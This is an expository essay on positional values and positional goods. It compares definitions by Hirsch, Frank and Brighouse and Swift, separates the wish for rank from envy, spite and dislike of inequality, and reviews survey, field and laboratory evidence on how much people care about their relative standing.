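# Positional and non-positional values, and why the wish for rank makes human preferences hard to combine

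## What makes a value positional?

A person values something positionally when they care how their share or standing ranks against other people's, and non-positionally when they care about the thing itself, whatever others have. If two neighbours each want a dry house, a builder with enough timber can satisfy both by mending their roofs. If each wants the larger house of the two, no amount of building can satisfy both, because at most one house can be larger than the other.

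A preference is a person's ordering of outcomes from better to worse. Utility is a number that represents how well an outcome meets a person's preferences. Aggregation combines many people's preferences into one judgement of which outcomes are better, and people disagree about how to do it. Utilitarians, as Parfit describes them, always aim for the greatest sum of benefits, while egalitarians will sometimes accept a smaller sum for a better distribution. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

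Suppose each neighbour's utility is 1 when she has what she wants and 0 when she does not. The pair who want dry houses start at (0, 0). Mending one roof takes them to (1, 0), mending the other takes them to (1, 1), and both steps are Pareto improvements. Their wants are mutually satisfiable, meaning that with enough resources both neighbours can have what they want at the same time. The pair who want the larger house can only be at (1, 0), at (0, 1) or, with equal houses, at (0, 0). No Pareto improvement is possible from (1, 0), because moving to (0, 1) gives one neighbour a unit of utility and takes a unit from the other. Game theorists call a contest zero-sum if gains and losses always cancel in this way. In *A Losing Game*, Drissen argues that real contests for rank are seldom exactly zero-sum. She also notes that the textbook defence of market competition is that it leads to a point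 where no Pareto improvement remains, and that this defence does not carry over to contests in which one side's benefit is the other side's loss.

### Valuing a thing by its rank

Phil Goetz defined positional values in 2010, while asking what a machine meant to serve everyone's values could do with them. A person who values non-positionally gives something in a category, such as a house, a value based on its properties. A person who values positionally ranks everything in the category by those values, then gives the house a new value based on its rank. If *n*(*x*) is the value of house *x* for its properties, then its positional value is some function of the rank of *n*(*x*) among all the houses being compared.

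Doubling *n* for every house therefore leaves every positional value unchanged. Positional value also depends heavily on which houses are compared. In an 1849 passage that Drissen quotes, Karl Marx described a small house that meets all its owner's social needs as long as the surrounding houses are also small. When a palace is built beside it, the house shrinks to a hut. A palace in another country would presumably not have changed how the owner felt about the house.

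Almost everyone values a house in both ways. Drissen points out that a house keeps out wind and rain however big the neighbours' houses are, but its owner is also pleased or annoyed by how its size compares with theirs. She prefers the term "goods with positional value" to "positional goods" because few goods are entirely positional.

Positional values are usually not mutually satisfiable, but either property can occur without the other. Goetz treated the two as one property. Someone who wants only to avoid falling behind the neighbours cares about relative standing, but everyone on a street can satisfy that wish at once if their houses are equal. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, notes that when people buy things that others will compare, they are often trying to stay level with their peers or match what passes for normal around them, rather than to win. Conversely, two people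 may each want the only cottage on a cliff for its view. Neither cares about rank, but only one of them can have it.

In *De Cive*, which appeared in English in 1651, Thomas Hobbes argued against the belief that human beings are born fit for society. He thought people seek company either for gain or for glory, by which he meant having a good opinion of oneself. As evidence, he described how people talk in company. When one guest tells a story about himself, the rest are eager to talk about themselves. When another reports a wonder, his listeners answer with miracles, which they invent if they have none. They also criticise whoever has left, so he thought one man was right to always leave last. Hobbes allowed that mutual help can increase everyone's gain, although he thought that dominion over others serves gain better and that all great and lasting societies began in mutual fear. But he argued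 that company does not increase glory, because if all men have glory, "no man hath it". Glory and honour consist "in comparison and precellence", that is, in surpassing others.

A few paragraphs later, Hobbes says the most common reason men wish to hurt each other is that many of them want the same thing at the same time and can neither enjoy it in common nor divide it. Unlike the wish for glory, which is about rank, this conflict requires only a shortage that nobody can fix. Modern writers on positional goods are divided in much the same way, with some defining these goods by shortage and others by comparison.

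### Three definitions of a positional good

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why people stayed attached to economic growth although its results kept disappointing them. Hirsch never defined the term in a sentence, but Tyssedal has rebuilt a definition from Hirsch's distinctions and examples. It begins by dividing the economy into two parts. In the material economy, output per worker keeps rising, and goods that are scarce today reach many more people later. In the positional economy, something prevents scarce goods from spreading in this way.

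Some goods are positional because their supply is physically limited. Nobody can make more Old Masters or natural landscape. In other cases the limit is social, and Hirsch described two mechanisms. Under what he called direct social scarcity, increasing the supply itself spoils the good. A status symbol stops being one when everybody owns it, because not everyone can have the pleasure of standing above others. Under incidental social scarcity, people enjoy a good for its own qualities but get in each other's way. Traffic fills the road, a new suburb cuts an older one off from the countryside, and an undiscovered resort loses that appeal as more visitors find it, though the place may be as beautiful as ever. Hirsch also put shared leadership in this group because he thought people enjoy it less than leading alone.

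All these cases involve a limit on supply. Tyssedal accordingly defines Hirsch's positional goods as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least without a loss of quality and at least in the short or medium term. The supply need only be nearly fixed because a few more houses can be added to a suburb without ruining it. The definition mentions the short and medium term because a new road can eventually relieve congestion. The word "scarce" excludes seawater, which is also fixed in amount but which nobody has to compete for.

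On Tyssedal's reading, such goods are called positional because of how people get them, and they need not have anything to do with a wish for rank. If employers have three attractive jobs to fill, the three best-qualified applicants get them. If two homes come up for sale in a sought-after district, they go to the two buyers able and willing to pay most. People's positions in the distribution of money or qualifications determine who gets the good, but they may care about those positions only as a means of getting it.

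Hirsch took part of this from another economist, Roy Harrod, who in 1958 had distinguished "democratic wealth", which could reach everyone, from "oligarchic wealth", such as a home in the choicest part of New York, which most people could never have. Hirsch seems to have thought his own distinction was the same as Harrod's. Tyssedal observes that the two overlap but do not quite match, since the congested road is positional for Hirsch even though it could serve everyone in the long run. Harrod's idea still helps explain why, in Hirsch's account, growth disappoints. Once growth has supplied most people with food, clothing and shelter, they turn to suburban homes, leisure land and superior jobs, which growth cannot multiply.

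Robert Frank, an American economist, shifted the emphasis of the concept from supply to comparison. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004) opens with the example of a nice suit, which is one that compares well with the suits other people wear. Frank has used much the same definition since the 1980s, with small variations. A good is positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with other goods in its category, and non-positional if it depends on this relatively little. Positionality is a matter of degree, and a whole category can be positional even if its supply could grow without limit. Housing is one of Frank's examples. His concept overlaps with Hirsch's at the top of a category, where the best places in any ranking are, in Frank's words, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic".

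Many of Frank's positional goods are status goods, which people buy to display wealth and win esteem, a practice Thorstein Veblen described in 1899 as conspicuous consumption. But Tyssedal shows that the class is wider. It includes a good school, because the school gives pupils an advantage over others whether or not anyone admires them for going there. It also includes headphones, which may sound worse to their owner once he has tried a better pair. The owner has compared two objects without comparing himself with anybody, so Frank's definition covers more than positional values in the sense of caring how one ranks among people.

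Most philosophers use a third definition, which Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift published in 2006. They define positional goods as those whose "absolute value" to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution of the good. Absolute value means how much use or benefit the owner gets. Brighouse and Swift's main examples are education, legal representation and means of political influence. A competent lawyer helps a defendant less when the other side hires a brilliant one, even if the defendant doesn't care about rank.

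Unlike Frank, Brighouse and Swift set no threshold for how much a good's value must depend on place. They therefore also count health as a "latent" positional good, because a healthy candidate has an edge in the competition for jobs. But people want health mainly for its own sake, and Tyssedal reports that they spend on it as they typically do on goods that are non-positional in Frank's sense. Findings about how people spend on Frank's positional goods may therefore not apply to Brighouse and Swift's.

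*Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass 2023) divides positional goods further into two kinds. Education is only "position-sensitive", because being better educated than others helps on the job market due to how employers happen to hire, and they could hire differently. First place in a race is "position-defined", because it consists in ranking above everyone else, which no change of custom could alter.

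### Beachfront land, a degree and a leadership job

These definitions often give the same answer for different reasons, and sometimes they give different answers.

| | Hirsch: fixed or near-fixed supply | Frank: value depends heavily on comparison | Brighouse and Swift: worth depends on the owner's place in the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beachfront land | Yes. Nobody can make more coast. | Only so far as buyers judge a plot against other people's plots. | Only so far as a plot is worth less to its owner when others have one too. |
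| University degree | An elite degree, yes. An ordinary one, no, where universities can readily award more. | Yes, where people judge it mainly against other degrees. | Yes as a means to a job, no as learning. |
| Leadership job | Yes. There is one post, and sharing it makes it less desirable. | Yes. Top jobs are among Frank's own examples. | Yes for the standing it confers, doubtful for the pay and the interest of the work. |

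Drissen and Tyssedal seem to disagree about beachfront land because they have different owners in mind. Drissen counts it as positional in the philosophers' sense as well as in Hirsch's, because an owner may value a beachfront house less as more of his peers acquire bigger ones. Tyssedal cites the foreshore, which is similar, as a good whose value does not depend on comparison, since people want it for access to the sea. An owner who bought the house to impress his colleagues loses something when they buy houses along the same beach, while an owner who bought it to swim loses nothing unless they crowd the water. Hirsch's definition applies in both cases because the land is in fixed supply. The other two definitions depend on what the owner gets out of the land.

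Drissen and Tyssedal disagree about whether a degree can be a positional good in Hirsch's sense. Drissen holds that credentials are not, because their number can grow. Tyssedal agrees about ordinary education where it has become widespread, but counts elite education as positional because its supply stays nearly fixed, and thinks that any education would once have qualified. A degree is a central case under Brighouse and Swift's definition. Drissen illustrates why with Ana and Ben, who both want to lead their political party. Ana has the better credentials, but if Ben improves his, hers become less valuable in the contest, even though she still knows everything she learned.

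The post that Ana and Ben want is a model case of a positional good in Hirsch's sense. Brighouse and Swift's definition fits the post less well than it fits the things people use to compete for it. Their definition concerns a person's place in the distribution of the good itself, and only one person holds the post, so there is barely a distribution to have a place in. If the party split the leadership between the two of them, each would get less honour, but the policy work might be just as absorbing.

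Tyssedal uses this to argue for returning to Hirsch. He argues that a candidate's place in the distribution of education matters because good jobs are scarce, so philosophers should start from that scarcity rather than from place. He thinks starting from place has misled them about levelling down, which means reducing what the better-off have without giving it to anyone else. His argument is a good one in the case of education.

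Scarcity is a weaker explanation when people want to rank high for its own sake. A person who simply wants to be first isn't using first place to get some other scarce thing, and the shortage exists only because people want to be above one another. Hirsch's definition does include status, under direct social scarcity, but it groups status with landscapes and Rembrandts, which people might compete for even if they took no interest in each other's standing. The cause of the shortage matters for reconciling the competitors, because a second beach just as good as the first would end a quarrel over the sea, while no similar increase in supply would end a quarrel over who is first.

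A good can therefore be positional in Hirsch's sense even if nobody holds a positional value, and writers cause confusion when they treat the two as the same. To prevent this, Tyssedal suggests the plainer names "fixed-supply goods" for Hirsch's concept, "comparative goods" for Frank's, and "place-value goods" for Brighouse and Swift's.

### Order and distance

People who care about relative standing may care about different features of it, such as order or distance. Suppose one neighbour has a house of 100 square metres and the other has a house of 101, which she then extends to 300. The first neighbour still ranks second, so the extension makes her no worse off if she cares only about order, but it makes her much worse off if she cares about distance.

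Harel Ben Shahar drew this distinction between ordinal and cardinal positional goods in *Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality* (2018), using cases that include the political power of parties in a multiparty parliament. Economists use the same terms. In *Wage inequality, labor income taxes, and the notion of social status*, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2019) call status ordinal when only a person's rank in the income distribution counts, and cardinal when the shape of the distribution also counts.

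Hiring can be purely ordinal, meaning that only the candidates' rank matters. If employers give three good jobs to the three best-educated candidates, then, as Tyssedal observes, narrowing the gap between the third and fourth candidates changes nothing, because the fourth still doesn't get a good job. Wealth as a condition of being taken seriously is closer to cardinal, because the size of the gap matters. Cass recalls Adam Smith's remark that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while a respectable day-labourer in the Europe of Smith's time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The poor man is excluded by his distance from what others have come to regard as ordinary, so if everyone above him grows much richer, he can drop further out of social life without falling in rank.

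Economists' predictions depend on whether people care about their rank (ordinal status) or about how far they are from others (cardinal status). In several earlier models of conspicuous consumption, changes at the top of the income distribution cannot by themselves alter how the poor or the middle class spend. *Cardinal Sins?*, a theoretical paper, assumes instead that people care about the gap between their own consumption and other people's, and shows that the effects of inequality depend on which kind of status people care about. Bilancini and Boncinelli reach a similar conclusion about using income tax to curb wasteful display. If status is ordinal, pre-tax inequality and the tax are substitutes, but this need not hold if status is cardinal.

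Some people may care about distance in a more complicated way than either model allows. *Do You Prefer Having Much More or Slightly More than Others?* reports a survey-based experiment with 924 participants in Israel, who enjoyed having more than others only when the gap was not too large. One survey in one country is weak evidence, and people have nothing at stake when they answer a questionnaire. But if the finding holds, these people want to be ahead without the others being far behind, and a purely ordinal account of their preferences would omit their concern about the size of the gap.

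### Envy, spite and dislike of inequality

The wish for rank is easy to confuse with several similar preferences, partly because they often lead to the same choices. Small examples can tell them apart. Each situation is written as two house sizes, the person's own first and the neighbour's second, starting from (100, 120).

Envy here means distress that somebody else has more. Cutting the neighbour's house down, from (100, 120) to (100, 100), removes the cause. Going on to (120, 100) does nothing more for envy, since nobody has more at (100, 100). A person who wants rank is not satisfied at (100, 100) and gets what she wants only at (120, 100). Someone who dislikes inequality prefers (100, 100) to both (100, 120) and (120, 100), even though the gap in the last case is in his favour. The egalitarians Parfit describes, who will give up some total benefit for a better distribution, need not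 be thinking about their own place in it.

Spite is a wish that another person should have less. A spiteful owner prefers (120, 60) to (120, 100), although her own house and her rank are the same in both. Here a cardinal wish for rank looks like spite, because someone who wants a wide lead will also choose (120, 60). An offer of (160, 100) can tell the two apart, because it gives the same lead of 60 square metres without making the neighbour's house smaller. Someone who wants the lead will gladly take it, but it does not satisfy the spiteful owner's wish that her neighbour should have less.

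Moral judgements of these attitudes also vary, and a critic who dismisses every complaint about relative position as envy usually conflates several of them. Cass quotes John Rawls's view that a person's position can be so much worse than others' that it wounds his self-respect, and that nobody can then reasonably ask him to overcome his rancour. Such a person may have no wish to rank above anyone and may only want others to stop looking down on him, which is something everyone could have at once.

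### Rank as an end and as a means

People also want rank because it helps them get something else. Passengers jostle to board an aeroplane early because the first on board find space for their bags. If the airline guaranteed every passenger a locker, most of the jostling would stop, and nobody would miss boarding ahead of others for its own sake. Their preference about rank came from a preference about luggage, which is non-positional and can be satisfied for everyone.

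Much of the concern with rank in education is of this kind. Cass collects several proposals for cutting the link between a person's relative education and the benefits it brings, which he calls "depositionalization". Brighouse and Swift mention equalising wages, assigning jobs by lottery, and reorganising work so that jobs become more equally interesting and responsible. Cass doubts that fully equal wages or job lotteries would find much support in liberal democracies. But a student who strives for the top of the class only to secure a decent living would lose that reason if a decent living came anyway. Likewise, once custom no longer demands the linen shirt, the labourer can do without it and lose nothing.

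Hirsch's definition helps to show the limit of this remedy. People stop wanting rank as a means once they have what they wanted it for, but some ends cannot be supplied to everyone. If good jobs multiply, applicants have less reason to outrank each other. A lottery for the leadership of a party, or for a house on a particular stretch of coast, would also stop people competing on education or income, because rank in either would no longer help them get it. But an ordinary shortage would remain, and all but one of the candidates for leader would still go without the post.

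When rank itself is the goal, nothing else can substitute for it. High status is plainly useful, and Tyssedal adds that people plausibly desire it for its own sake as well. It is hard to measure how much of the desire is of each kind, because high status usually comes with money, company and deference, and the person may have wanted any of these. Clearer evidence would come from a person who has everything else that rank can bring and still seeks a higher one. Goetz thought that such people exist, and that explaining their wish as a wish for something else denies that status is among the things people value. Like the neighbour who already has a dry house but wants the larger one, such a person can be satisfied only by a higher place, which requires someone else to be in a lower one.

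## How much do people care about their rank?

Much of the research on this question goes back to a survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earned $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, the respondent earned $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, although everyone in it, including the respondent, earns less.

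Solnick and Hemenway asked people to make similar choices about many other goods. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that quotes their papers, lists physical attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods in 1998 and vacation time as the least. In a second survey, published in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional. Respondents to that survey cared more about their relative position in good things, such as restaurant meals, than in bad ones, such as unpleasant dental work.

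Economists can turn such a choice into a number. Let *x* be a person's own income and *y* the average income of others, and suppose that the person's utility is

*u* = (1 − *γ*)*x* + *γ*(*x* − *y*), which simplifies to *u* = *x* − *γy*.

The marginal degree of positionality, *γ*, is the share of the benefit of an extra dollar that comes from moving up relative to others. If *γ* is 0, only the person's own income matters, and if it is 1, only the gap between her income and other people's matters. A person is indifferent between two worlds when *γ* equals the difference in her own income divided by the difference in other people's. In the Harvard survey this is 50,000 divided by 175,000, or about 0.29, so anyone who chose the lower income has a *γ* at least that high. *With whom, and about what, do we compare?* (Mageli, Mannberg and Heen, 2021) cites an estimate by Alpizar and colleagues that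 about 45 per cent of the benefit of a higher income comes from the rise in relative income.

This formula measures distance from the average, but the survey could not distinguish a wish to be far above the average from a wish to rank high, because the person who is ahead in the first world is also ahead by a wide margin. The survey also could not show that respondents wanted a high relative income for its own sake. Prices were the same in both worlds, but homes in a sought-after district still go to whoever can pay most, so even a person with no interest in rank had some reason to choose the $50,000.

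### Adding an equal option

The Harvard survey let respondents choose only between having more than others and having less, so people who hated being behind had to choose being ahead, even if they had no wish to be. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, therefore repeated the survey with a third option, in which the respondent has the same as everyone else. Most respondents expressed egalitarian rather than positional preferences, and Celse concluded that the earlier result was an artefact of the design.

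Later surveys support his objection, but not so strong a conclusion. In *Levels and Subjects*, Mageli (2021) surveyed Americans online and received 1,119 complete answers. In one version of her income question, respondents chose between earning $2,000 a month while others averaged $2,300, earning $1,700 while others averaged $1,400, and earning $1,700 like everyone else. About 43 per cent chose to be ahead, 32 per cent chose the highest income and 25 per cent chose equality. In *Greed and Social Preferences*, Macko (2025) offered the same kind of choice to 137 people with an average age of 29. For income, 51 chose to be ahead, 32 the highest amount and 54 equality.

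| Good | Survey | Ahead of others, with less (%) | Behind others, with more (%) | Equal to others, with less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in a college entrance test (SAT) | Mageli | 55 | 27 | 19 |
| Income | Mageli | 43 | 32 | 25 |
| Size of house | Mageli | 25 | 37 | 38 |
| Vacation days | Mageli | 25 | 42 | 34 |
| Own intelligence | Macko | 39 | 18 | 44 |
| Income | Macko | 37 | 23 | 39 |
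| Own health | Macko | 18 | 42 | 39 |
| Own education | Macko | 18 | 39 | 44 |
| Sleep | Macko | 15 | 58 | 27 |

The third option makes the positional answers more informative. In Mageli's example, respondents earn $1,700 whether they choose to be ahead or equal, but other people earn $300 less if they choose to be ahead. Those who chose to be ahead therefore preferred that others have less, even though they gained no income themselves. They may have wanted the lead itself, or the better homes and jobs it might bring. A dislike of being behind cannot explain their choice, because choosing equality would also have prevented that.

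People who chose equality also cared about other people's incomes, since they gave up $300 to avoid having the highest income for themselves but less than others. The formula cannot describe them, because preferring equality to being ahead requires a *γ* below 0, while preferring equality to the highest income requires a *γ* above 0.5. About two thirds of Mageli's respondents turned down the highest income, but only the 43 per cent who chose to be ahead showed any sign of wanting rank. A survey without the equal option would have put many of those who chose equality in the same group.

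Differences between goods are harder to interpret. Mageli set the amounts so that, for every good, *γ* had to exceed one third for a person to prefer being ahead to having the most. But the proportion people had to give up to be ahead varied, from about 7 per cent of a test score to 10 per cent of a house's size, 15 per cent of an income and 17 per cent of a year's vacation days. The test score may have attracted the most positional answers partly because people had to give up so little of it. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because more people chose to be ahead in income than in house size, even though they had to give up a larger proportion of income.

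Test scores are also the good for which rank is most obviously a means to something else. American colleges use them to compare applicants, and as Mageli notes, a score matters for how it compares with other people's. In Macko's survey, only 24 of 137 people wanted to be ahead in their own education, although Brighouse and Swift treat education as a central positional good. Macko's respondents may have been thinking of what they would learn rather than the competition for jobs.

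According to Mageli and her co-authors, earlier studies generally found that people cared more about their position in visible goods, such as houses and cars, than in leisure. But Mageli's respondents were almost exactly as likely to want to be ahead of others in house size as in vacation days. The finding that health is less positional has held up better. In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, Celse and Grolleau (2021) found that most people wanted everyone to have the same amount of various health attributes, though positional answers were significantly more common when an attribute affected physical appearance.

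### Who is choosing, and whom they compare with

People may hide a wish to be ahead because they do not want to seem envious. To test this, Mageli asked about half her respondents to choose for an imaginary grandchild instead of for themselves. Of those choosing for a grandchild, 46 per cent chose to be ahead in income, compared with 39 per cent of those choosing for themselves. For house size, the shares were 27 and 22 per cent. She found no significant difference for test scores, apartments or vacation days. The income result fits the idea that people conceal some of their concern with rank, but a grandparent may also want a child to be ahead because a relatively high income brings opportunities.

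Richer respondents might also find it easier to sacrifice income for rank, since an extra dollar matters less to them. Mageli randomly varied the amounts, so some people saw incomes four times as high as others. The share who wanted to be ahead rose from 40 per cent at the lowest incomes to 45 per cent at the highest, while for test scores it fell from 58 to 53 per cent. These changes are small, and for houses and apartments the amounts made no significant difference. The answers therefore do not seem to depend much on the amounts in the question.

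Mageli, Mannberg and Heen asked people about income, work performance, beauty, physical strength and followers on social media, and told them that the others in each world were friends, colleagues or people in society generally. More respondents wanted to be ahead of an anonymous member of society than of friends or colleagues. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because psychologists had found that people tend to compare themselves with friends and others close to them. Respondents tended to care more about their position in areas that mattered to their sense of who they were.

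*Money and Success*, a survey on siblings and birth order, found that people cared most about their position relative to friends, then parents, then siblings. Together, the two surveys suggest that people are less likely to want to be ahead of those they are close to. Affection may be the reason, since choosing to be ahead of a sister also means choosing for her to have less.

How far ahead people are may matter too. Solnick ran a new survey more than ten years after her first work on positional goods, and the University of Vermont summed it up as "just ahead of the Joneses". This resembles the Israeli experiment in which participants enjoyed having more than others only when the gap was not too large.

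A weakness of all these surveys is that respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly or by giving the answer that makes them look best. They also have to imagine how satisfied they would be in a hypothetical society. Other researchers have looked for signs of concern about rank in people's actual lives.

### Neighbours' earnings and income rank

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched a national survey of Americans with data on average earnings where they lived. The study used interviews conducted between 1987 and 1994 with 8,944 people in couples, who rated how things were from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours reported lower happiness. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with about as much unhappiness as an equal fall in a household's own income. In the formula above, this would mean a *γ* close to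 1, roughly double the estimate by Alpizar and colleagues.

Because the survey followed the same people over several years, Luttmer could argue that the result did not come from unhappy people choosing to live in rich areas. The effect was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours, as one would expect if they were comparing themselves with those neighbours. This is compatible with the finding that people are less eager to be ahead of friends than of strangers, because someone can have no wish to outrank his friends and still feel bad when they all become richer than he is.

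*Reference Income & Well-Being*, an unsigned analysis, ran a similar test on 2.1 million Gallup interviews from 2008 to 2017 and found that richer neighbours went with lower well-being only among middle earners. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their lives 0.13 lower in the richest tenth of counties than in the poorest. Low earners rated their lives 0.06 higher in the richest counties, and high earners rated theirs about the same in both. The analysis does not weight the sample to match the population, and it gives each county a fixed income, so it cannot show what happens as neighbours grow richer. It is weak evidence against Luttmer's finding, but it gives some reason to doubt that richer neighbours make everyone less happy.

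A link between neighbours' earnings and happiness cannot isolate the wish for rank, because it combines all the ways that neighbours' wealth affects people. A rich area may have better schools and safer streets, which benefit its poorer residents. A neighbour's pay rise may suggest to someone in the same trade that his own pay will soon go up. But rich neighbours can also outbid a household for a better home, and the household may then be unhappy about the home rather than its rank.

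Luttmer compared people's earnings with an average, which measures their distance from it rather than their rank. In *Money and Happiness*, Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010) tested whether rank matters more. They used seven years of data from the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed members of the same households every year, and ranked each person's income among those of similar people. Rank predicted life satisfaction, but neither the person's income nor the average income of the comparison group had any effect once they took rank into account. People also seemed to give more weight to those above them than to those below.

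If this is right, a pay rise makes a person more satisfied only if it moves him past somebody, and the people he passes become less satisfied. But income and income rank rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate. An extra £1,000 moves someone past many people in the middle of the distribution, where incomes are close together, and past very few at the top. Rank may therefore predict satisfaction well partly because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. A higher income rank also tends to bring a more secure job and more respectful treatment, either of which could make a person more satisfied even if he never thought about his rank.

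### Finding out what others earn

*Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez, 2012) avoided some of these problems with an experiment. The economists told a randomly chosen group of University of California staff about a newspaper's website that listed the salaries of California's public employees, then surveyed staff about their jobs. Being told about the website made employees who earned less than the median for their department and occupation less satisfied with their pay and jobs, and more likely to say they would look for other work. It had no apparent effect on employees above the median. A person's rank in the department mattered more than the size of the difference in pay.

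Chance decided who heard about the website, so personality and working conditions can't explain the difference between the groups. But a lecturer who learns that most of her colleagues earn more may conclude that her employer is treating her unfairly, or that she could earn more elsewhere. Either conclusion would make her unhappy with her pay and likely to look for another job, even if she didn't care about outranking anyone. Higher earners showed no effect, which also counts against a general wish to be ahead, because we would expect some of them to enjoy learning that they were. But they may already have known or assumed it.

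In 2001, Norwegian tax records became easy to search online, and people could look up the incomes of their neighbours, relatives and colleagues. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) studied the results using surveys from 1985 to 2013. After the change, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction grew by 21 per cent.

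The website did not make anyone richer or poorer, so it must have affected people by changing what they knew about each other. A poorer Norwegian might have been unhappy to learn how low his income ranked. He might also have been ashamed that his neighbours could now look him up, or they might have begun to treat him differently. In the first case the cause is his rank, and in the others it is his status, meaning the esteem that people attach to that rank. These causes call for different remedies, since someone who minds only how others treat him would have no complaint if they treated him well again.

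Fewer studies measure behaviour than reported feelings. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that professional athletes performed worse when their salaries were below average and fell further behind. The effect was stronger where pay differences were larger and in high-performing teams. Relative pay may therefore affect what people do as well as how they answer surveys. But a player might also try less hard because he thinks he deserves more, and a club that expects a player to decline might hold down his pay before his performance drops.

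### Paying to make others poorer

Laboratory experiments can remove many of the practical benefits of rank. When players are anonymous and leave after an hour, coming first does not help them get a home or a job. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are people willing to pay to reduce others' incomes?*, put people in groups where some received more money than others, partly through betting and partly through arbitrary gifts. Each player could then give up some of her own money to destroy other players' money. Nearly two thirds did, and the players who had more money had more of it destroyed.

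No player could gain money by destroying someone else's, so the destruction is strong evidence that people cared about what the others had, but weaker evidence that they cared about rank. A player might have destroyed the winnings of those who received the arbitrary gifts because she thought the gifts were unfair. She might also have acted out of envy or spite, or because she expected other players to destroy her money first. Some people may have tried destroying money because it was the main thing to do in the experiment.

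In *Preferences over income distribution*, Cetre, Lobeck and colleagues asked participants to choose between pairs of bonus distributions for a small group, and the choices affected real payments. When participants did not know which bonus they would receive, all of them preferred the more unequal distribution as long as it left nobody worse off and somebody better off, whether luck or merit decided the bonuses. Once they knew their positions, 75 per cent still preferred that distribution, but 25 per cent chose to reduce inequality by taking money from the top, even though this benefited nobody.

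Participants who objected to inequality itself should also have objected to it before they knew their places. The 25 per cent objected only afterwards, so they seem to have cared about where they themselves stood. But taking some money from the person at the top narrows the gap without necessarily putting anyone else first, so it looks more like envy, or a concern with the size of the gap, than a wish for a higher rank.

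The two experiments also give very different figures for how many people will destroy money, which is a reason not to treat either figure as a fixed fact about people. The experiments' rules differ in several ways, including whether some players had received arbitrary gifts and whether players could attack each other directly.

### How strong is the wish for rank?

The surveys give a rough lower limit on how much people care about rank. About four in ten of Mageli's respondents would accept 15 per cent less income to be ahead instead of behind, even when they could choose equality. That is a lot of income to give up, and at least some of them were probably thinking of more than what a high relative income could buy. But no study described here shows how much people would still want rank if they could have those other benefits without it. In the field studies, the evidence that people are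 unhappy at having less than others is clearer than the evidence that they want to have more than others.

People differ greatly in how they answer. Macko measured dispositional greed, a lasting desire to have more than one already has, and found that greedier people chose equality less often. They chose both of the other options more often, so greed was not specifically a wish to outrank people. Large differences between people remained after she allowed for greed and the type of good. By her estimates, a person one standard deviation above average in the remaining tendency to choose being ahead over equality had nearly four times the average person's odds of doing so.

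It is less clear who cares most about rank. *Money and Success* found that people without siblings were the most concerned with their relative position, and that people whose parents had often compared them with their siblings were more concerned than others. Upbringing may therefore strengthen the concern, but people who care about rank may also be more likely to remember being compared. One study quoted in the Overcoming Bias post found that women care more than men about relative income, but Solnick and Hemenway in 2005 and Mageli in 2021 found no significant gender difference.

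None of this evidence identifies anyone who wants rank above everything else, to the point of giving up any amount of income, health or companionship for it. To detect such people, researchers would have to keep increasing the sacrifice required for a higher rank and see whether some people still accepted it. Each survey question offers only one trade, so a person who would sacrifice everything gives the same answer as one who would sacrifice at most 15 per cent of her income. Boyce, Brown and Moore's finding that only rank matters does not identify such people either, because it concerns the effect of income on satisfaction, and nobody in their data had to choose between rank and health.

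People who want rank above everything else could still exist. If they were one in a thousand, Macko's sample of 137 would most likely contain none of them, and Mageli's sample of 1,119 would contain about one. That person's answers would not stand out among those of the 43 per cent who chose to be ahead.

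## Is competition for rank a zero-sum game?

Writers on status often call competition for it a zero-sum game. The epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett, whom Drissen quotes, give as their reason that people cannot all improve their status relative to each other, so if some gain, others lose. That reason is not enough, because a game is zero-sum only if the gains and losses add up to exactly zero. People who use the phrase about rank may have any of three claims in mind:

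- The number of places in a ranking is fixed.
- One person can rise only if another falls.
- The people who rise gain exactly as much wellbeing as the people who fall lose.

Suppose a chess club ranks its members from best to worst. If the player in third place jumps to the top, she gains two places, and the two players she passes lose one each. Places gained and lost always cancel like this if the membership stays the same and the club allows no ties. With ties, the second-place player could become joint first without the leader losing a place. If a beginner joined, every existing member would rank above one more person, and none would lose a place.

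Competition for rank can change total wellbeing, even though one player can rise only if another falls. Suppose the second-best player overtakes the leader. Let *b* be how much more the top place is worth to her than second place, and let *a* be how much more it is worth to the old leader. Total wellbeing changes by *b* − *a*, so it rises if the new leader cares more about being top than the old one does, falls if she cares less, and stays the same only if they care equally.

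### Win-lose instead of zero-sum

Drissen illustrates this argument with Ana and Ben, the two candidates for the leadership of their party. Suppose Ana wins. If leading the party was her only lifelong dream and Ben cared less about it, she gains more than he loses. If Ana's gain is +5, Ben's loss could be −1 or −10. The sum would be zero only if both wanted the post equally, which would be a coincidence.

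Someone might object that the candidates' feelings don't matter, because the post brings power whether or not its holder cares about it. Drissen replies that the gains and losses would still be unlikely to match. Ben keeps the same job, and although he now stands lower relative to Ana, her new power was not taken from him. In other contests, the loser may lose far more than the winner gains. When rich households compete to have the biggest house, each gains a little prestige, but the competition can push up prices across the neighbourhood until poorer people have to move away.

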